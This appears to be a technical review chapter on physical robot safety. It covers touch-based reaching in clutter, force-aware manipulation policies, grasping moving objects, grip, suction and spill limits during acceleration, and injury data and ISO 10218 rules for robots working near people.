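Bartunek, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026), in *No Need to Look!*, tested how much a robot can do with touch alone. They covered an industrial arm with ten pads of a commercial skin that normally just stops the robot on contact. The arm, which had no camera, swept over a table, lowering itself at each step until a pad touched something. Because the pads are large, from 12 centimetres square to 40 by 15 centimetres, the robot then probed that area with its gripper, using a force sensor in the wrist to locate the object.

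With one object on the table, this took 197 seconds, compared with 1,198 for searching the whole table with the gripper. The robot cleared the object in 85.7% of 210 real trials. However, Bartunek and colleagues had filled the hollow objects with stones so that the wrist sensor could detect them. The objects then weighed between about 450 grams and a kilogram. An empty plastic cup might have moved without the sensor detecting it. The skin also missed some contacts because of hardware faults.

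After a failed grasp, the objects usually fell over. The rubber mat on the table probably contributed, since an object on a surface with more friction tips when pushed at a lower point. Searching by touch is therefore better suited to finding fruit among leaves, one of the uses Bartunek and colleagues suggest, than to finding glasses on a shelf.

Partial sensor coverage also restricts how a robot can move. The robot in *SPICE* (2026) reaches through dense plants by touch. If a branch blocks its way completely, it pushes the branch down rather than going over it, because going over would make parts of the arm without sensors more likely to touch the plant.

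### Reaching through clutter with a sensitive forearm

*Manipulation in Clutter with Whole-Arm Tactile Sensing* is an early demonstration of how to use such a skin. Its controller treats contact below a certain force, typically 5 newtons, as harmless, so the robot can touch any number of things as long as it keeps each contact near or below that limit.

At each moment, the controller models every contact as a small spring and calculates the joint movement that brings the hand closest to its goal without making any predicted force too high. Suppose the forearm is pressing on a box with 3 newtons, and the controller estimates the contact's stiffness at 1,000 newtons per metre. The arm can move 2 millimetres further into the box before the force reaches 5 newtons. If the object is instead a pillow with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the arm can move 2 centimetres. In one trial, the robot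 updated its stiffness estimates as it pushed into a real pillow, and reached its goal sooner than when it assumed everything was stiff.

The experimenters tested the controller on a real arm reaching into plastic leaves that hid fixed blocks of wood. They compared it with a simpler controller that had the same soft joints but moved the hand straight towards the goal, using the skin only to stop when a contact passed 15 newtons. The simpler controller passed that limit in 19 of its 20 attempts and reached one of the five goals. The controller that used touch throughout never passed the limit and reached three of the goals.

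The difference was similar in 2,420 simulated reaches among fixed and movable cylinders. The touch-guided controller reached 78.6% of its goals on the first attempt, with an average maximum force of 13.3 newtons, compared with 30.5% and 72 newtons for the simpler controller. Both arms had the same low stiffness, so the comparison shows how much the feedback adds.

The controller can also apply a lower force limit in a region that someone has marked as fragile. In one demonstration, this limit was 2 newtons. Force limits prevent crushing much more reliably than toppling. A 2-newton limit might keep a glass from cracking, but about 1.1 newtons near the rim can be enough to tip it.

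This controller plans only one step ahead and has no camera. *TACTIC* (Madan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines skin along the arm with a camera and a learned model that predicts how contacts will change over several steps. The software uses the model to test many possible movements, concentrating on those that change how hard the arm presses, and scores them on progress and force. It gives firm contacts more weight than light brushes, so that one noisy sensor doesn't dominate the choice. A real robot used the method to turn a life-size manikin onto its side and move its limbs. Contact with real people requires limits based on what a human body can tolerate.

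### Taking an object out of a packed cabinet

Reaching a point in clutter is easier than bringing something back out. In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing*, Brouwer, Citron and colleagues (2025) studied both reaching for an object and retrieving it, using a cabinet shelf measuring 53 by 38 centimetres with 32 centimetres of headroom. Each scene had 25 to 28 randomly placed obstacles, which covered 42% to 52% of the shelf. The red target at the back was a cardboard tea box or one of two kinds of aluminium can, and there was almost never a path to it that avoided contact.

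The robot had a slim hand with a suction cup at the tip, a camera beside it, and soft touch sensors along both sides. The touch sensors could detect forces of about 0.5 newtons. The robot also estimated the total force on its hand from the torques in its joints, but this method could reliably detect only changes of about 3.3 newtons or more. If a glass tips at 1.1 newtons, the touch sensors would detect the push, but the estimate from the joints would not reliably detect it.

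To set the force limits, Brouwer and colleagues drove the robot into a plastic cup and a tea box, three times each, until the cup cracked or the box buckled or tore. They averaged the highest forces and rounded up, which gave limits of 26 newtons in total and 6 newtons at any single point on the touch sensors. They then multiplied both by the robot's reaction time, 0.8 seconds, to get limits on impulse. These limits are fairly lenient, because an average of breaking forces leaves no safety margin and a short, hard knock may not count as a failure if the force drops quickly.

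An operator then controlled the robot remotely to record 100 demonstrations. The operator saw the hand camera's view, a picture of the touch readings, the suction signal and a warning that turned red at 80% of either force limit. If the robot exceeded a limit, the demonstration ended and the operator had to repeat the scene, so the training data contained only retrievals that stayed within both limits.

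Brouwer and colleagues trained four policies on the same demonstrations. All four received the camera image, the hand's position and the suction signal. One had no force data, one had the force estimated from the joints, one had the touch readings, and one had both. Each policy attempted the same 40 new scenes. An attempt succeeded if the policy brought out the target within two minutes without exceeding a force limit.

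Every policy with force data succeeded more often, finished faster and had fewer failures from excessive force than the policy without it. The policy with both kinds of force data had the most successes, 80% more than the policy with neither. That increase is relative, so it could mean a rise from 10 successes to 18 or from 20 to 36. The policy with only the joint estimate was the fastest.

The policies differed even more in how they reacted to high force. Brouwer and colleagues counted how often the hand moved less than half a centimetre in the 0.8 seconds after the force exceeded 26 newtons in total or 6 newtons at a single point. This happened 412 times with the policy that had no force data and 22 times with the policy that had both kinds of force data.

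Policies that lacked either kind of force data also ran out of time more often. Some backed away from objects that were barely touching them, and some left the cabinet without the target. Brouwer and colleagues suspect that these policies had learned false cues. For example, if the operator often moved right because of a strong push from the left while a yellow box happened to be in view, a policy without touch might learn to move right whenever it saw a yellow box.

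That explanation also suggests that the comparison is limited, because the operator reacted to force readings that some of the policies never received. Those policies were trained to imitate decisions without the data behind them. A camera-only policy might do better with demonstrations from an operator who also had only the camera, though that operator would probably press harder. The success criteria also did not cover fallen objects, so a robot could topple several obstacles and still pass.

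### Do force-aware policies press more gently?

Since 2025, many research groups have added force data to vision-language-action models. Most report how often the robot succeeds, but Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FAVLA*, also measured how hard it pressed. They compared five models on a real robot. One of them, π0, uses only camera images, the robot's own position and an instruction. The other four (ForceVLA, two versions of TA-VLA, and their own FAVLA) also receive readings from a force sensor in the robot's wrist.

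| Model | Average peak force, fitting a gear | Average peak force, flipping a box |
|---|---|---|
| π0 (no force data) | 12.5 N | 12.8 N |
| TA-VLA, force input only | 13.0 N | 13.9 N |
| TA-VLA, also trained to predict force | 13.5 N | 11.0 N |
| ForceVLA | 10.9 N | 12.6 N |
| FAVLA | 7.6 N | 10.9 N |

Force input did not reliably make the robot gentler. Both versions of TA-VLA pressed harder than π0 when fitting the gear, and the simpler version also pressed harder when flipping the box. ForceVLA was gentler than π0 on both tasks, but only by 0.2 newtons on the box.

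FAVLA differs mainly in how quickly it uses the readings. A force sensor can take 100 to 1,000 measurements a second, but earlier models often reduce that rate to match a camera that takes about 15 pictures a second. FAVLA has a large, slow network for images and language, and a smaller one that adjusts the motion. The large network predicts how much the force is about to vary, and the small one runs more often when the predicted variation is larger, such as at the moment of contact. Another component changes how much weight the model gives to force and vision at each stage.

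Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time. Training the model to predict force raised its success rate on the gear from 63% to 70%, but the average peak force also rose, from 12.5 to 13.6 newtons. Faster updates brought the force down to 12.0 newtons. The component that balances force and vision cut it much further, to 7.6 newtons, and raised success to 90%. They attribute this drop in force to better aim, because the robot knocked the gear against its base less often. On the box, the same component raised success from 80% to 95%, but the peak force rose slightly.

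Better aim may explain why robots sometimes become both gentler and more successful. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) describes two ways a robot fails to insert a plug. If the plug is misaligned, it presses against the rim of the socket and the force builds up. If it is aligned but the robot stops too early, the force stays too low. Fixing either problem raises the success rate, but correcting the alignment makes the robot gentler, while correcting the early stop makes it press harder.

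FAVLA pressed harder on unfamiliar objects. With a smaller gear, its average peak force rose from 7.6 to 13.6 newtons. That was more than π0 had used on the familiar gear, but less than TA-VLA's 20.6 on the smaller one. With a differently shaped, more slippery object to flip, FAVLA's force rose from 10.9 to 15.2 newtons, slightly more than TA-VLA's 14.6. These figures are averages across trials, so some trials must have had higher peaks. None of the tasks involved reaching past objects that could fall.

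Other recent models provide less evidence about force:

- *ForceVLA2* (2026) builds hybrid force-position control into a vision-language-action model. It reports higher success than π0 on five tasks and fewer cases of the arm overloading.
- Lee and Lim (2026), in *VisForce*, let an operator set a desired force for each fingertip of a robot hand. The grip tightened consistently as the setting rose, but the hand grasped and lifted an egg in only 70% of attempts.
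- *Force2Act* (2026) points out that policies trained on demonstrations reproduce the forces in those demonstrations, which fails when a task needs more. Its own policy scales the planned force with the resistance it measures, and succeeded in 93.8% of trials on a simulated benchmark, compared with 77.0% for the best alternative.

Applying more force against more resistance is useful for turning a heavy block, but it could be harmful in a cupboard, where resistance may mean that a glass has jammed. Copying the force of gentle demonstrations would be safer there, although *Force2Act* treats this as a weakness.

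*Imp-ACT* (2026) explains that adding a soft controller to a policy after training may also put the robot in situations that the demonstrations never covered, because changing the stiffness changes how the arm responds to errors and contact. It instead varies the stiffness during the demonstrations and records it along with the motion.

None of these results is a guarantee, and Kim and colleagues find little formal support for safety in long tasks with a lot of contact. Zhang and colleagues note that most safety-focused learning methods for such tasks output a target position, force or stiffness and leave the motor torques to a conventional controller. Engineers can set limits in that controller, including a cap on how far the commanded position may be ahead of the hand's actual position. The cap would apply even when the policy misjudges an unfamiliar object, but it would not soften the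 initial impact.

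## Grasping and carrying objects at speed

Most of the robots described so far moved slowly and reached for objects that stood still. Such a robot can pause and look again if it is unsure, but not if the jar it needs is passing on a conveyor belt. Researchers call it dynamic grasping when the motion of the object, the arm or the surroundings affects the result. The robot has to close its hand where the object will be, then hold it while the arm speeds up and brakes.

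### The object has moved since the camera saw it

A robot needs time to capture an image, process it and start moving its arm. If this takes 150 milliseconds and a jar is travelling at 0.3 metres per second, the jar moves 4.5 centimetres before the arm responds. A gripper that opens 1.5 centimetres wider than the jar has only 0.75 centimetres to spare on each side, so a finger will hit the jar.

Learned policies often add to the delay. Many vision-language-action models output a batch of movements at once, and the robot carries out several before it uses a new image. If each movement takes 50 milliseconds, the fifth starts 200 milliseconds after the first. If the image was already 150 milliseconds old when the first movement started, it is 350 milliseconds old when the fifth starts, and a jar moving at 30 centimetres per second has travelled 10.5 centimetres since the image was taken.

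*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu et al., 2026) measured the effect of delay by varying it in simulation. With the target moving at 10 centimetres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds reduced the success rate of π0.5, a newer version of the π0 model, from 86.5% to 74% at grasping a bowl and from 71.5% to 40.5% at setting a bowl down on a moving plate. Success at placing fell further because the bowl had to land within a 3-centimetre zone around the plate's centre.

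In those tests the arm also stood still while it waited for each new batch of movements. The robot can avoid these pauses by continuing with the old batch while it calculates the next. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, this raised π0.5's success at dropping a package into a moving basket from 48.5% to 81.5%. It barely helped another model, GR00T N1.7, which went from 30% to 32%. A drawback in clutter is that the arm keeps following the old batch for a moment after a neighbouring glass has shifted.

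### Aiming ahead of the object

If the robot can predict the object's path, it can aim ahead to make up for the delay. Akinola, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Grasping with Reachability and Motion Awareness*, describe a system that does this in four steps:

1. Software tracks the object's position and orientation, and a neural network predicts them up to two seconds ahead. The prediction covers less time as the hand gets closer.
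2. The software reduces a list of 100 stored grasps to about ten. It keeps the five that the arm can reach most easily at the predicted position, and the five most likely to work at the object's speed and direction. Meeting the object head-on usually works better than chasing it from behind.
3. The robot picks the grasp nearest to its current position. It adapts its previous path instead of planning a new one, so the arm doesn't swing back and forth between different routes.
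4. Once the hand is close, the software makes a final prediction. The hand moves in and travels with the object for a tenth of a second as it closes.

A simulated arm caught objects moving at 5 centimetres per second in 87% of trials. It succeeded in 85% when there were three fixed obstacles nearby that it was not allowed to knock over. In open space, success fell to 28% without prediction, and to 68% when the arm chose from ten random grasps instead of the filtered list.

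The simulator gave the software exact object positions, which a real camera cannot provide. On a real belt with no obstacles, moving at about 4.5 centimetres per second, the robot succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts. Two of the three failures involved a tomato can that only just fitted between the fingers.

The robot corrects its aim until the final approach, which relies on a prediction of the object's position one second ahead. If a belt moving at 5 centimetres per second ran a fifth slower during that second, the hand would be a centimetre off. That error would hardly matter for a narrow object, but it would probably ruin the grasp on the can.

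### Objects that are both moving and crowded

Chen, Kiyokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Grasping of Moving Objects in Dense Clutter*, tested a robot on groups of three or five objects packed together on a real conveyor belt. A camera on the robot's hand first views the group at an angle. Software matches each object to a similar one in a database, retrieves the grasps stored for that match, and rejects any in which the gripper would hit a neighbouring object. The camera then moves directly above the belt to measure its speed.

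The robot also has to check that it can arrive in time. It predicts where the group will be in one second, plans a grasp there and moves its hand close to that point. It then adds half a second for the final approach to the time this took. If the total is 1.3 seconds, for example, the robot is too late, so it tries the position the group will reach after two seconds. If it gets there early, it waits.

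| Objects on the belt | Success at 5.5 cm/s | Success at 11 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical | 84% | 75% |
| Three different | 86% | 71% |
| Five different | 78% | 64% |

These rates cover only the grasps that the robot attempted. With five objects, it attempted 71% of the intended grasps at the lower speed. It often missed the rest because the second object reached the end of the belt too soon. At the higher speed, where it had to take only one object, it attempted 84%. Counting the grasps it did not attempt, it retrieved a little over half of the intended objects at either speed.

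To reduce planning time, the software used GPT-4o to narrow the database to five likely matches for each object. Without this step, the robot attempted fewer than half of the intended grasps at the lower speed and almost none at the higher one.

A grasp counted as a success if the object reached the box without falling, so the results don't show how often the robot disturbed other objects. Chen and colleagues report that the arm sometimes hit objects that were still moving while it carried the grasped one away. The software had accounted for nearby objects when planning the grasp but did not update the plan for the trip to the box.

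Obstacles that move independently are harder still. In simulated tests of a mobile robot, *Visibility-Aware Mobile Grasping in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports success rates of 58% to 82% in static scenes and 41% to 67% in scenes with moving obstacles. When the experimenters removed the part of the system that takes speed into account, collisions in the scenes with moving obstacles rose by a third.

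### Why slowing the belt may not help

Slowing the belt as a precaution can make some learned policies less successful. In *SWEEP-Bench*, Honda, Sakamoto and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on demonstrations at belt speeds from 10 to 40 centimetres per second, then tested them on 80 simulated tasks. Six of the models did best at medium speeds. In a hand-checked sample, these six acted before the object arrived in 48% of trials at the lowest speed and after it had passed in 69% at the highest. The simulator paused while each model calculated, so computing delay did not cause these timing errors. The models had learned the average timing of the demonstrations and used it at every speed.

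In clutter, a gripper that closes too early may grab the wrong object. Adding two earlier images, from which speed can be estimated, helped only three of the eight models. Even the best model, DynamicVLA, averaged 51.5% with those images.

Giving the model the belt's speed as a number worked better. On a real belt moving at 5 to 20 centimetres per second, π0.5 scored 31 out of 100 without the speed, 80 with the true speed, and 66 with a speed estimated from camera images. The robot got half a point for touching the target without completing the task, so these scores are not success rates. On a crowded shelf, such a touch might knock the target over.

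Another approach is to train the model to predict how the scene will change. *Long-WAM* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a world model with a policy, so the robot predicts the next moments of video and chooses its movements to match. The humanoid robot grasped cups from a belt in all 20 trials at 3 centimetres per second and in 18 of 20 at 7.5 centimetres per second, while π0.5 succeeded in 15% of trials at the lower speed and none at the higher one. On a desktop graphics card, the optimised system takes 107 milliseconds to produce each batch of movements, during which a cup at the higher speed moves 8 millimetres.

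The gains are sometimes smaller. *ForeTime-VLA* (2026) also trains a policy to anticipate motion, and its robot completed 19 of 30 grasps on a slow belt and 11 of 30 on a fast one. π0.5 completed 13 on the slow belt and 2 on the fast one.

### Catching a thrown object

Robots can catch thrown objects that move far faster than anything on these belts. Gravity largely determines a ball's path, so software can predict it from a few measurements. In *Becoming a Fruit Ninja* (2026), a robot arm caught 26 of 30 baseball-sized objects that people tossed by hand. Most failures occurred because the motion-capture cameras did not reliably detect the ball. In *Catch, Throw, Repeat* (2026), a robot and a person threw a ball back and forth, and 87.2% of 320 rounds succeeded. The failures include throws by the person that were out of the robot's reach.

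Unfamiliar shapes are harder to catch. The two-handed system in *DyDexHandover* (2025) succeeded in 99% of test throws with objects it had trained on and about 75% with new ones.

A catching hand has to meet the object and absorb its energy. A 150-gram ball at 4 metres per second carries 1.2 joules. Stopping it within 2 centimetres takes an average force of 60 newtons, but if the hand moves back with the ball for 12 centimetres, the average falls to 10 newtons. The catcher in *DyDexHandover* moves this way to keep the object from bouncing out, and the humanoid in *Catch It All!* (2026) draws its hand back during long throws. Moving back requires free space behind the hand, which a full cupboard doesn't have.

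### How hard to squeeze when the arm brakes

Once the robot has the object, the arm's own acceleration can shake it loose. Suppose two pads hold an object of mass *m*, each pressing with force *N*. Friction must support the weight, *mg*. If the arm also accelerates horizontally at *a*, parallel to the pads, friction must supply a further force *ma*. The two forces are at right angles, so their combined size is *m*√(*g*² + *a*²). The pads can supply at most 2μ*N*, so the grip holds if

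*N* ≥ *m*√(*g*² + *a*²) / 2μ

A one-kilogram object with a friction coefficient of 0.5 needs 9.8 newtons from each pad when the arm is still. If the arm brakes at 10 metres per second squared, it needs 14.0 newtons. A grip of 12 newtons therefore holds the object until the robot brakes that hard, perhaps because a person has come too close.

The object may keep slipping after the arm has stopped, because friction is usually lower between surfaces that are already sliding. If the coefficient drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the pads can hold only 9.6 newtons, slightly less than the object's weight, so the object slides out of the hand and falls. If it leaves the hand at a height of 1 metre and close to the arm's original speed of 1 metre per second, it lands up to 45 centimetres ahead, so stopping the arm to keep it away from a person can throw the object towards them.

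Squeezing harder prevents this only if the object can withstand the force. Amazon's Stow robot gripped everything with 80 newtons and crushed some lightweight boxes. A fragile object must be gripped firmly enough not to slip but gently enough not to deform, and hard braking raises the minimum force needed. If the one-kilogram object deforms above 12 newtons, no grip can hold it without deforming it once the arm brakes harder than 6.9 metres per second squared.

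A gentler stop takes more space. From 1 metre per second, the arm stops in 5 centimetres at the harder rate and 7.2 at the gentler one. To stop gently within 5 centimetres and keep hold of the object, the arm has to travel at no more than 0.83 metres per second, about a sixth slower. That is a reasonable reduction near people, but it applies throughout the trip because the robot may need to stop at any time.

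Better pads that raise the friction coefficient to 0.8 would reduce the grip needed during the hard stop to 8.8 newtons without slowing the robot. The robot can also turn its hand so that one pad is directly in front of the object as the arm brakes. That pad then pushes the object to a stop, and friction has to support only the weight. This works for a planned stop, but an emergency stop may come while the arm is moving in another direction.

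### Suction cups that let go

Suction cups make the limit harder to calculate because they stretch before they fail. In *GOMP-ST*, Avigal, Ichnowski and colleagues (2022) had a robot find the limit by experiment. The robot lifted steel blocks 2,367 times at different accelerations while a pressure sensor recorded when the cups lost their seal. A neural network learned which accelerations caused failures, and a planner looked for the fastest path that avoided them.

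The robot carried blocks weighing 1.3 to 1.7 kilograms over an obstacle, with 60 trials for each planner.

| Planner | Blocks held | Average time, by block weight |
|---|---|---|
| No limit for the suction cups | 0 of 60 | 1.4 s |
| Limit calculated for rigid cups | 60 of 60 | 2.3–4.5 s |
| Learned limit, strict setting | 60 of 60 | 2.4–2.8 s |
| Learned limit, medium setting | 59 of 60 | 1.8–2.0 s |
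| Learned limit, loose setting | 30 of 60 | 1.7–1.8 s |

The medium setting took 33% to 46% longer than the planner that dropped every block. Loosening that setting saved at most about 10% of the time but lost half of the blocks. Because faster carrying can lead to drops with so little warning, operators should not set the speed by increasing it until something falls.

The network needed the last six accelerations as input. A version given only the current one dropped every block, probably because the suction cups take more than a tenth of a second to stretch and let go. The blocks were smooth, flat steel. The cups would leak air on a bag or a dusty box, which might come loose at a much lower acceleration.

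### Tilting a glass to keep it full

A robot can spill tea from a mug even when its grip is secure. When the arm accelerates forwards, the tea surges backwards, as if gravity were pulling it down and back. The robot can prevent a spill by tipping the mug's rim forwards, so that this pull points at the base, and by tipping the rim backwards while braking. The sideways effect cancels when the tangent of the tilt angle equals *a*/*g*, where *a* is the mug's horizontal acceleration and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. This angle is about 17 degrees at 3 metres per second squared and 46 degrees at 10.

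Ichnowski, Avigal and colleagues built this into a motion planner in *GOMP-FIT* (2021). The planner looks for the fastest path that avoids obstacles and keeps the combined pull within a chosen angle of the container's axis. For fragile objects, it can also limit the total acceleration.

The planner was tested with glasses of beads, filled so that the beads would start to spill at a tilt of 15, 20, 30 or 45 degrees. It spilled none. Without its acceleration limits, it spilled about 90% of the beads. A version that limited only jerk, meaning how quickly the acceleration changes, spilled 46% to 54%.

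Avoiding spills added almost no time when there were few obstacles and the glass could tolerate a large tilt. It added about 30% with a tall obstacle and a 45-degree tolerance, and about 50% with few obstacles and a 15-degree tolerance. The other planners still spilled 37% to 100% of the beads when given as much time, partly because they used the extra time to take longer paths. The test therefore doesn't show that a slow, direct motion would spill.

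Beads also don't slosh the way liquids do. The robot carried a glass of wine over a barrier without spilling, but Ichnowski and colleagues describe this test as mostly qualitative and did not try the other planners with wine.

The tilt has to match the acceleration, which is a problem in an emergency stop. A level glass with a 15-degree tolerance can brake at only about 2.6 metres per second squared without spilling. It would need 19 centimetres to stop from 1 metre per second. To stop within 5 centimetres, the arm would have to carry the glass at about half that speed.

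An object can still slip from the gripper when the robot stays within the acceleration limit for fragile objects. Ichnowski and colleagues set this limit at twice normal gravity, including gravity itself, which allows a horizontal acceleration of about 17 metres per second squared. At that limit, a one-kilogram object with a friction coefficient of 0.5 would need a grip force of 19.6 newtons. The planner therefore needs a separate limit for slipping, based on the force the gripper can safely apply.

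### Carrying objects on a tray

A robot can carry delicate objects on a tray to avoid squeezing them, and it can carry several at once, but only friction holds them in place. On a level tray, an object slides when the acceleration exceeds μ*g*, which is 3.9 metres per second squared for a friction coefficient of 0.4. It may tip before it slides. A bottle with a 7-centimetre base and a centre of mass 12 centimetres above the tray starts to tip at about 2.9 metres per second squared, but if its centre of mass is only 7 centimetres up, it slides first.

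The robot may not know where an object's centre of mass is, for example when it carries a closed box. Heins and Schoellig (2024), in *Robust Nonprehensile Object Transportation with Uncertain Inertial Parameters*, plan motions that allow for this uncertainty, using "sticking constraints" to keep the object from moving relative to the tray. The robot has to move cautiously enough for the least stable case, so a bottom-heavy box travels more slowly than it needs to.

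Tilting a tray into the acceleration also reduces the friction needed to keep its load in place. *Keep it Upright* (2023) uses a controller that repeatedly replans the motion of a wheeled robot's arm, so that the robot can carry objects quickly while avoiding obstacles. *Robotic Nonprehensile Object Transportation with a Hanging Tray* (2026) uses a simpler method, a freely swinging tray that tilts in roughly the right direction as the wheeled base moves, even if the arm stays still. The tray needs clear space to swing, so it is better suited to a corridor than to a confined space such as a cupboard.

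### Detecting a slip in time

The robot can also use a light grip and tighten it when the object starts to slip, as the PR2 did. The robot doesn't have to move more slowly to do this, but it must react before the object leaves its fingers.

*Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reports that people grip objects slightly harder than necessary and tighten their grip about 74 milliseconds after a tiny slip. This reflex relies mainly on the skin of the fingertips and becomes slower and weaker if they are numb.

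A robot can in principle react faster. In *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping* (2026), software detected a slip in about 20 milliseconds and needed another 10 to calculate a stronger grip. In the live trials, however, data reached the controller in batches, which stretched the total delay to 100–400 milliseconds. The robot therefore increased its force in one large step, which is riskier for a fragile object than a series of small ones.

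Whether the robot responds in 30 or 100 milliseconds could decide whether the object falls. In the hard stop described earlier, sliding friction supplies 9.6 of the 14.0 newtons needed to hold the one-kilogram object. With this 4.4-newton shortfall, the object slides about 2 millimetres in 30 milliseconds. In 100 milliseconds it slides about 2.2 centimetres, which may take it off the end of a small pad. The stop from 1 metre per second lasts 100 milliseconds, so a robot with a 400-millisecond delay would respond long after the arm had stopped.

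Slip detection is better suited to unexpected conditions, such as a wet mug or a heavy jar, than to braking. Because the controller itself commands the stop, it could tighten the grip at the same time. Some robots also use learned filters to block motions that are likely to cause a drop. If an object cannot withstand a tighter grip, the arm still has to travel slowly enough to stop gently.

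## Working within reach of a person

If someone reaches into the cupboard for a plate while the robot is lifting out the mug, the robot's arm could hit the person's hand or trap it against the cupboard wall. Hot tea could spill from the mug, and the robot could knock a glass off the shelf onto the person's foot.

These injuries have different causes, so no single safeguard prevents them all. A free hand bounces away from the robot arm, and the harm depends mainly on the arm's speed and on how hard and broad the surface is. A trapped hand can't move away, so it has to stop the whole arm, which may then keep pressing. A knife in the gripper can cut at forces that would be harmless from a padded surface. Hot tea can injure without any force, since water at 60°C can cause a serious burn in about five seconds. A falling glass keeps moving after the robot has stopped.

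### A death in South Korea

Clamping has killed people. In November 2023, a man from a company that installs industrial robots was checking one at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea. The robot, which lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets, seized him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of his injuries.

Police told the Associated Press that the robot's sensors detected boxes, and that security footage suggested the man had walked up to it holding a box, which probably triggered the grasp. Many news outlets reported in their headlines that the robot had mistaken him for a box, but one official rejected this, saying the machine was too simple to make that kind of mistake. The investigation was still open, so the cause was less certain than the headlines implied.

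The two explanations call for different remedies. Better recognition might help a robot that mistakes people for boxes. But a robot that cannot detect people at all will reach for a box even when a person is holding it, and that person is safe only if someone has locked the robot's motors or a separate sensor stops the robot.

Fences give little protection to people who have to go inside them to install or test a robot. In 2015, while a team was setting up a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Germany, the robot crushed a contractor against a metal plate.

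### Knives, screwdrivers and sharp edges

In *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2011) investigated injuries from sharp tools held by a robot. According to Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen*, the robot stabbed and cut silicone, a dead pig's leg and the arm of the study's leader, who had volunteered.

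In one test, the robot moved a kitchen knife towards a silicone block at 0.25 metres per second. At the time, ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, recommended this speed for robots working with people. The robot's target point was 8 centimetres inside the block, and its software did not react to the contact. The knife went in 3.5 centimetres, with a force of 220 newtons.

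By contrast, Haddadin and colleagues consider a blunt knock at up to 2 metres per second a very limited risk if the person is free to move. A blunt impact is over too quickly for the robot to soften it, but a stab takes longer. At 0.25 metres per second, a knife needs at least 0.14 seconds to penetrate 3.5 centimetres. A robot that detected the contact within 20 milliseconds and braked at 10 metres per second squared would stop after about 8 millimetres. Skin on the back of the hand is about 2.3 millimetres thick, so the knife could still cut the person, but much less deeply.

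In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) looked for combinations of mass and speed that would not cause an open wound. They dropped weights onto pig claws in 351 tests and onto chicken drumsticks in 117, using both as stand-ins for a human hand trapped against a surface. Each weight ended in a metal wedge, a pointed corner or the edge of a 1.5-millimetre-thick sheet.

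On the pig claws, the corner injured muscle at speeds above 1 metre per second, even with a mass of 0.6 kilograms. The sheet damaged bone above the same speed with a mass of 2.6 kilograms. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that a robot can avoid open wounds at less than 0.5 metres per second, and in some cases at up to 1 metre per second if the arm and its load are light enough.

The researchers checked this with a real robot, which drove a screwdriver into pig claws at 0.1 metres per second and the edge of a circuit board into other claws at 0.2 metres per second. The 29 hits on bone left 21 marks and no cuts. But both speeds were well below 0.5 metres per second, and the drop tests included only three trials of each combination.

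The corner cut chicken skin at an average force of 78 newtons and pig skin at 496. Chicken skin is thinner than the skin on a human hand, and slaughterhouses heat pig skin, which makes it tougher. The pig results may therefore make sharp objects look safer than they are.

*Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (Micheler, Leibbrand and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test collisions between a robot and a human hand that is free to recoil. The test uses two pendulums, one representing the robot and the other a human arm, with a pig's foot as the hand.

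### Keeping a safe distance

ISO 10218 now takes the held object into account. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain that the 2025 edition incorporated most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people, and turned its recommendations into requirements. The new edition drops the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the whole application, including the task and the objects involved. For example, an arm that is acceptable near a person when carrying a towel might not be acceptable when carrying a knife.

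The standard describes two main ways to protect people while the robot is moving. One is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors measure the distance to the nearest person and the robot slows or stops before that person can reach it. In simplified form, the required distance is

*S* = *v*_h(*T*_r + *T*_s) + *v*_r*T*_r + *v*_r²/2*a* + *C*

Here *v*_h is the person's speed and *v*_r the robot's, *T*_r is the time the system takes to react, *T*_s is the time the robot takes to brake, and *a* is its deceleration. *C* is a margin for things like measurement errors and an outstretched arm.

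Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.25 metres. An arm moving at 0.625 metres per second takes 0.4 seconds to stop, made up of the reaction time and 0.25 seconds of braking. In that time the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres and the arm covers 0.17 metres. With the margin, the required distance between the person and the arm is 1.06 metres.

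When the arm moves at 1 metre per second, the required distance from a person grows to 1.48 metres. Even a barely moving arm needs 0.49 metres, because the person keeps walking while the system reacts. Someone reaching into the same cupboard as the robot is almost certainly closer than that, so the robot has to stop.

A common way to apply the rule is to place a laser scanner near the robot and define two zones around the robot. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the robot slows steadily as a person crosses the outer zone and stops when the person enters the inner one. If the outer zone starts 2 metres away and the inner one 1 metre away, the robot runs at half speed when the person is at 1.5 metres. The paper's system records where people walk and proposes better zones.

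Frequent stops can make a robot almost useless in a busy space. Parma and colleagues simulated a robot that repeatedly picked up and put down objects for 15,000 seconds while a recording of a person's movements played. Under the usual separation rule, the robot averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed only 41 rounds.

A revised version of the software predicted the closest the person would get during a stop, using the person's acceleration as well as speed. A version that could also swerve completed 994 rounds but strayed far from its path. Another version slowed down and could leave its path only within set limits. Its average path error was 63% smaller than the swerving version's in simulation and about half as large on a real arm. Staying close to the path matters more in a cupboard than in open space, because an arm that swerves away from a person's hand could knock a row of glasses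 off the shelf.

### Limiting the force of a contact

The other main protection, power and force limiting, allows contact but limits how much it can hurt. ISO 10218 distinguishes free impact, in which the body part can recoil, from clamping, in which it can't. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition lists limits for 29 body areas and requires installers to measure the forces and pressures of possible contacts.

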